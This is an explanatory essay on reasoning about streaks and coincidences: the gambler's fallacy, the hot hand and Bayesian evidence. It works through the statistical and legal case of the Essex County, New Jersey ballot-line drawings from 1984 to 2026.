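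Lottery players show both this error and its opposite. Players in Denmark bet about 2 percent less on numbers that had won the week before. But when a number had won at least twice in a row, they bet more on it the longer its streak lasted.

Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos suggest that believing results balance out quickly can lead people to believe that results persist. Someone with the first belief expects too few streaks. When chance produces the usual number, it seems like too many, and the person concludes that something is making the results persist. In an early experiment by Edwards, people watched 1,000 random draws. In the first 200 draws they predicted that streaks would end, and in the last 600 they predicted that streaks would continue, as this theory implies.

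Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, tested more than 12,000 people in five experiments. Most participants predicted five tosses of a fair coin, so luck alone decided who did well. They later forecast how many of 20 further tosses they would predict correctly. The forecast should have been ten regardless of their earlier results, but each extra success raised it by an average of 0.7 to 1.2 tosses, depending on the experiment. In three experiments, participants could bet on their next five predictions, and those who had done well took bigger risks.

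Knowing about probability helped only a little. Even participants who answered all four probability questions correctly raised their forecasts by 0.5 to 0.6 for each success. Participants also showed some signs of the gambler's fallacy from one toss to the next, so people can expect a short-term reversal while trusting that their overall luck will continue.

### When a run should continue

Expecting more heads after many heads is reasonable if we aren't sure that the coin is fair. In one experiment by Roberts and colleagues, some participants just watched five tosses of a virtual coin. Each head raised their forecast for the next 20 tosses by 0.87 heads. Someone with a beta prior would react this way if their prior were equivalent to having already seen nine heads and nine tails, which is very little confidence in a coin's fairness.

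Someone who is 99 percent sure that the coin is exactly fair, and gives the remaining 1 percent to an unknown bias, would forecast only about 0.7 more heads after five heads than after five tails. The participants' forecasts differed by more than four heads.

Participants had some reason to doubt the virtual coin, since a programmer could easily rig it. Those who had unusually good or bad results with it were more likely to say that its outcomes weren't random. People who tossed a real quarter themselves showed no such pattern, but their forecasts still followed their past success.

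In sport, a run can continue for ordinary reasons, such as a player's confidence or fitness. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky found that basketball players scored about as often after a hit as they did overall, and concluded that players don't have a "hot hand". Many people took this as proof that fans were seeing patterns in chance, but Josh Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a statistical error in the comparison.

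The error appears in as few as three tosses of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible sequences have a head on the first or second toss. The share of those heads that are followed by another head averages 5/12 across the six sequences, not 1/2. A player who scores as often after a hit as overall is therefore doing better after hits than expected by chance. After correcting for this, Miller and Sanjurjo found evidence of a real hot hand. Benjamin thinks it is still unclear whether fans exaggerate it.

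### Unstated priors or faulty shortcuts

These experiments have two broad interpretations. People may reason well from priors that the experimenter can't see, or they may use shortcuts that work in some situations and fail in others, such as judging how closely a result resembles their idea of randomness.

A shortcut based on resemblance has trouble explaining why people judge the rats and psychics differently, since 63 males look just as random as 63 heads. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who rely on resemblance expect even a small sample to match its source closely. This should make them read too much into small samples, but Benjamin finds very little evidence that they do.

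Priors may also explain some differences between people. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, asked 264 people how random some coin-toss sequences looked. Those who thought the tosses were less random were more likely to believe in conspiracy theories (correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 on two measures) and in the supernatural (0.38). Someone who thinks hidden forces are common should be quicker to suspect that one is affecting a coin. But the correlations don't show which belief came first, and another team found no link between conspiracy beliefs and judgments of randomness.

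Hidden priors explain conservatism less well. Participants who doubt that the experimenter drew the cards fairly should revise their estimates less than the textbook answer requires. But to stop at 70 percent after seeing 40 marked cards in 60, they would have to think there was a 60 percent chance that the cards were uninformative. Distrust also can't explain why people revise their estimates too much after weak evidence.

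Augenblick and colleagues explain both errors with a model in which people have only an imprecise sense of how strong a piece of evidence is, so they adjust it towards the strength they are used to. This is sensible when an imprecise sense is all they have, but it produces wrong answers when the exact numbers are available. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, which fits the model.

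Other results don't fit any consistent set of beliefs. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked people about tosses from very long random sequences. After five heads in a row, people put the chance of another at 39 percent on average. When the five heads came from randomly chosen places in the sequence, they put the chance of heads at another random place at 41 percent. A belief that a coin corrects itself from one toss to the next could explain the first answer but not the second, because it wouldn't make tosses from random places balance out.

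The results of Roberts and colleagues are also hard to explain by doubts about the coin. Someone who predicts heads five times and is right every time has more reason to suspect a simple bias than someone who switches between heads and tails. Yet past success had a stronger effect on the people who switched.

Neither interpretation explains everything, but how well people do seems to depend on the type of task. They do well when they can draw on long experience of causes and effects, and when they only need to say which result is more suspicious. They do worse when an experimenter gives them numerical probabilities and asks for a numerical answer. Benjamin finds that in such tasks they give too little weight to both the stated priors and the evidence. Intuition is therefore more useful for deciding which runs are worth a calculation than for predicting the result.

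### Errors to watch for

Anyone judging a real run can guard against the most common mistakes:

- Don't judge a run by its percentage alone. Nineteen heads in 20 tosses and 95 in 100 have the same share of heads, but they provide 34 and 202 decibels of evidence for an unknown bias over a fair coin.
- Write down the likelihood ratio of each weak clue before adding it to the others. A series of clues that each seem to mean something may add up to very little.
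- Look up the base rate even when the story is convincing, and use it in the calculation.
- Before betting that a run will end or continue, name the condition that would make it do so, and ask whether that condition still holds.
- Before crediting somebody with a gift for prediction, work out how many people would have done as well by guessing. About one person in 32 will correctly call five tosses in a row.
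- Don't settle on "coincidence" or "cause" too soon. Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, point out that believers accept causes that don't exist and sceptics dismiss ones that do, often because both stop considering other explanations too early.

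## A case worked through: the Essex County ballot drawings

On 13 August 1984 Nicholas Caputo, the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew lots to decide which party would get line A, the top line on the November ballot. Politicians regard it as the best position. Caputo was a registered Democrat. The Democrats won line A, as they had in 39 of the previous 40 drawings, and Republicans sued. The account of the drawing below comes from the Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985).

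### What the witnesses saw

Two Republicans, Barbara Thomas and David Wildstein, watched from the public side of a counter with a glass partition above it. They said that Caputo read out the procedure, slid an ashtray of open capsules through a gap in the glass, and told them not to touch. He let Thomas look inside the box and held up the paper slips, and Wildstein could read the parties' names on them.

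Caputo then took everything to a desk behind him, folded the slips and put them into the capsules, which were about three-quarters of an inch long. The witnesses said they couldn't see this in detail because of the distance and the way he had turned his body. He put the capsules into the box, shook it and reached in. He opened the first capsule and said "Democrat", then opened the second and said "Republican".

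State law required matching capsules, a well-shaken box, and a clerk who didn't know which capsule he was drawing. It also gave any local voter the right to witness the drawing. Nobody in the room objected at the time, but the plaintiffs later argued that they hadn't been able to witness it properly, and that witnesses should be allowed to touch the capsules.

### What the court decided

The trial court found no evidence of fraud and refused to order a new drawing, and an appeals court agreed. The state's Supreme Court ruled in July 1985, long after the election, and all six justices let the drawing stand.

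Five of them joined an unsigned opinion. They thought Caputo had not fully complied with the law, though they didn't specify how, and wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance." Even so, they ordered nothing. They suggested that in future the clerk should:

- leave the empty capsules on view before the drawing
- stand close to the witnesses, with no barrier
- put the capsules together in front of them
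- face them throughout
- show them the slip from each capsule

The sixth, Justice Robert Clifford, wanted to require these steps. His separate opinion also contains the best-known words in the case, "ONE in FIFTY BILLION!", although *Ballot Draw Day* (Wildstein, 2026) presents them as part of the court's 6–0 decision. The court's unsigned opinion, headed *per curiam* ("by the court"), gives the odds more plainly as less than one in 50 billion. Neither side had offered a figure. The justices suggested this one at the hearing, and the plaintiffs accepted it.

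### Reproducing the number

A fair draw between two parties puts the Democrats first half the time, so any exact series of 41 results has a probability of 1/2⁴¹. In 41 of these series the Republicans come first once, and in one they never do. The chance of a result at least this favourable to the Democrats is therefore

**42/2⁴¹ ≈ 1 in 52 billion.**

The run needs explaining because there is an obvious alternative to chance. Somebody who could control the drawing would probably want their own party at the top of the ballot.

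We only hear about Essex County because its run was remarkable, so we should allow for all the other places where somebody might have noticed one. If each of the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States had held 41 fair drawings, the chance of a run this favourable to the clerk's party in any of them would be only about 1 in 17 million. Allowing for a hundred equally unlikely patterns in each county would raise that chance to about 1 in 170,000. As with the newspaper story about ten heads in a row, the other counties make no difference if we only want to know whether Essex County's drawings were fair.

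Now suppose that something tilted the draw so that the Democrats would come first 95 percent of the time, and that this hypothesis has a prior of only one in a million, or −60 decibels. Each of the 40 Democratic first places adds 2.8 decibels and the one Republican first place subtracts 10, for a total gain of 101.5. The odds end at 41.5 decibels, or about 14,000 to 1 in favour of the tilted draw over a fair one.

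We chose 95 percent after seeing the run, which makes the hypothesis look better than it should. If we instead assume that the tilt could have given Democrats any chance of first place from 50 to 100 percent, all equally probable, the final odds are about 2,600 to 1. The 95 percent hypothesis also fits the run well on its own, since Democrats would average 39 first places in 41 drawings.

### Which drawings to count

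Caputo's side accepted the arithmetic but disputed which drawings to count. They preferred to include only those since 1968, when a change in the law introduced capsules, and to leave out three that deputies had made. That left 14 drawings by Caputo, and the Democrats came first in all of them. His expert gave no figure but described the odds of such consistency as "much lower" than "not negligible".

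| Record | Chance of a result this favourable in fair draws | Odds on a tilt, from a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | Odds on a tilt, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 41 | 1 in 52 billion | 14,000 to 1 for | 14 million to 1 for |
| 14 of 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 125 to 1 against | 8 to 1 for |

With the full record, we would reject a fair draw whichever prior we started with, but with the shorter one, the answer depends on the prior. A prior of one in a million seems too low to me for a drawing in which a member of one party prepares the capsules where witnesses can't see them clearly, though reasonable people could disagree about how much higher it should be.

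Leaving out the deputies makes sense if we want to know what Caputo did, but we should include them if we want to know whether the county's drawings were fair.

The 41 drawings also can't all have been for general elections, because Caputo had been clerk for 24 years and that drawing takes place once a year. Wildstein recalls that Caputo's winning record included primaries, with the local Democratic organisation's candidates getting the top line. A primary drawing can have more or fewer than two sides. If three groups of candidates had competed, a fair draw would have put the organisation first only a third of the time, making the run even less probable. If the organisation had been unopposed, it was certain to come first, so the drawing provides no evidence.

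If we give a tilted draw a prior probability of one in a million, it still ends up more probable than a fair draw as long as at least 27 of the 41 drawings, including the one the Democrats lost, were real contests between two sides.

### The hidden conditions

| Hidden condition | How it could produce the run | What we know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair draw | By luck | A result this favourable has a chance of 1 in 52 billion |
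| Capsules that feel different | The clerk recognises a chilled or marked capsule by touch | Republicans suspected this, but the trial court found no evidence of fraud |
| Poor mixing | The clerk loads the capsules in the same order each time and takes the top one | The witnesses said that he shook the box |
| Misread slip | The clerk announces "Democrat" whatever the slip says | Wildstein recalls seeing the word on the slip in 1984 |
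| Unreliable record | Somebody miscounted the earlier drawings | Caputo himself gave the count of 40 in 41 under oath |

An unreliable record is the weakest of these alternatives. Printed ballots show which party was on line A, and about 20 of the 40 recorded Democratic first places would have to be wrong for the true results to be typical of fair draws.

A misread slip is harder to exclude. Wildstein, a plaintiff writing more than 40 years later, describes only the slip from the first capsule. If both capsules had contained a slip marked "Democrat", he would have seen the same thing. Showing the second slip too, as the justices suggested, would rule this out.

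Wildstein guessed that Caputo had frozen one of the capsules or dented it with a fingernail, but he writes that he still doesn't know how it was done. A trick that worked only with capsules also can't explain the drawings before 1968, when the clerk drew paper cards and the Democrats lost at most once.

The Democrats' advantage also doesn't seem to have depended on Caputo doing the drawing himself. Since they lost only one of the 41 drawings, they must have come first in at least two of the three that deputies made. Wildstein adds that after 1985 Caputo began letting his deputy draw, and the Democrats still got line A. But the deputy worked in the same office and may have used the same equipment, so this weakens only explanations that require Caputo's personal skill.

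The court's suggestions would help with some of these conditions more than others, because they all concern what witnesses can see, and nobody can see that a capsule is cold. Clifford thought the law didn't give witnesses a right to touch the capsules, and the trial court had worried that handling by other people could cause as much suspicion as it removed. Caputo made a similar point, saying that some of the papers had been dented when witnesses handled them in the past.

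### The later run of Democratic first places

Christopher Durkin, also a Democrat, has been the county clerk since 2006. On 14 August 2023 Michael Byrne, a Republican candidate for the state Senate, asked a judge to stop that afternoon's drawing. According to Raw Story's *Republican sues over 'statistical impossibility' of NJ Democrats' winning streak*, Byrne alleged that the Democrats had come first in all 18 of Durkin's general election drawings. He wanted a nonpartisan monitor and capsules that witnesses could inspect by hand.

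Fair draws would produce eighteen in a row about once in 262,000 attempts, and a 95 percent tilt makes such a run about 104,000 times as likely. From a prior of one in a million, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 against a tilt. But anyone already convinced that the county's earlier drawings were tilted has reason to start with a higher prior, just as finding one two-headed coin in a box is reason to suspect the others. From a prior of 1 in 100, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a tilt.

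The length of the run is uncertain. Raw Story reported that the Republicans had most recently come first 17 years earlier, while the local reporter Elliott put it at 19 years and Byrne said 1999. A small miscount would matter little, since even 16 in a row has a chance of only 1 in 65,536.

Judge Robert Gardner refused to stop the drawing. Later that day Durkin held it, and the Republicans came first.

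Byrne then alleged that this drawing had been manipulated too. In a court filing, he said that Durkin had told him beforehand, "I think you'll be happy with the process," and had rummaged for ten seconds before picking a capsule. The following year, in Insider NJ's *Byrne will Witness and Document the 2024 Line A Drawing* (2024), he said the result appeared to have been engineered because of the lawsuit. Durkin's remark is weak evidence, because a clerk confident in a fair procedure could easily have made it. To judge the ten seconds, we would need to know how long Durkin had taken in earlier years.

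The Republican win itself is only weak evidence for Byrne's theory. If Durkin could choose the winner and had decided to choose the Republicans, they were certain to win, compared with an even chance in a fair draw. Their win therefore adds at most 3 decibels of evidence, and less if we account for Byrne proposing this version after seeing the result.

Durkin replied in a written statement that each drawing is fair, open to the public and completely separate from the previous year's. But 18 straight wins have a probability of 1 in 262,000 if the drawings are fair and separate, so Durkin denied a tilt without making the run any less surprising.

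The lawsuit ended without a trial. Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed it because Byrne and his lawyer had stopped pursuing it. The lawyer said the judge had found no proof of fraud. He also said he planned to challenge the drawings again.

The Republicans have had the top line at least three times since Byrne sued. They were on row A in the Essex County Clerk's *Official General Election Sample Ballot* (2025) and again in the Essex County Clerk's *Official Special General Election Sample Ballot* (2026), for that April's vote. These three results are 30 decibels of evidence against a constant 95 percent tilt. They aren't evidence against a tilt that ended when the lawsuit began, because the later draws would then have been fair.

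Primary drawings have also raised suspicion. In April 2024, candidates endorsed by the county's Democratic organisation were drawn first in all four contested races on one ballot. Gothamist gives the chance of this as 4.2 percent, or 1 in 24. Scott Salmon, an election lawyer, said the odds suggested it was no accident, but he hadn't attended and claimed no evidence of wrongdoing. An observer from a reform group who did attend saw nothing improper. New Jersey has 21 counties, and if each had held four similar contests, the chance of such a result in at least one county would be about 59 percent. This case deserves much less suspicion than the runs on line A.

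That October the clerk settled a separate federal case about the design of primary ballots. The *Order approving settlement and dismissal as to defendant Essex county clerk* (2024) requires the clerk to hold a separate primary drawing for every office, in which each candidate has an equal chance of first place. The agreement applies to future primaries and doesn't establish whether the earlier drawings for line A were fair.

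### From improbable to proved

The figure of one in 52 billion is not the probability that the drawings were fair, let alone that Caputo was innocent. The odds of 14,000 to 1 concern whether the drawings were fair, but they don't show the mechanism or who was responsible.

Suppose we had thought beforehand that any tilt was equally likely to come from the clerk, someone else in the office, or poor mixing that nobody intended. If each would give the Democrats first place 95 percent of the time, the run is equally probable under all three, and each still has a probability of about one-third. We would be almost certain that the drawings were tilted, yet think it more likely than not that the clerk hadn't rigged them. Clifford drew a similar distinction, blaming the system and not Caputo, who had not made all 41 drawings himself.

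How much proof a court should require is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Punishing an innocent clerk is a serious injustice, while asking a clerk to face the witnesses is hardly a burden. The justices were therefore consistent when they rejected blind chance as the explanation, left the 1984 result alone and still asked for a better procedure. I think they were wrong to leave the improvements to the clerk's discretion. Nearly 40 years later, Gothamist described Durkin drawing pill-sized capsules from a wooden barrel. Salmon says that New Jersey's counties already use software to select police officers for random drug tests, and that it could make the drawing and leave a record for others to check.

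Salmon had more success with a drawing in Orange, a city in the same county. He alleged that officials had snipped a corner off some paper slips to recognise them by touch. In March 2024, Judge Gardner found that the city clerk had conducted the drawing "improperly and unlawfully", and the city had to hold another (Wildstein, 2024, *New ballot draw in Orange changes order of candidates*). In the new drawing, the mayor moved from first to third. The case involved only one drawing and no remarkable odds, but the complaint described a physical method and reached the judge before the election.
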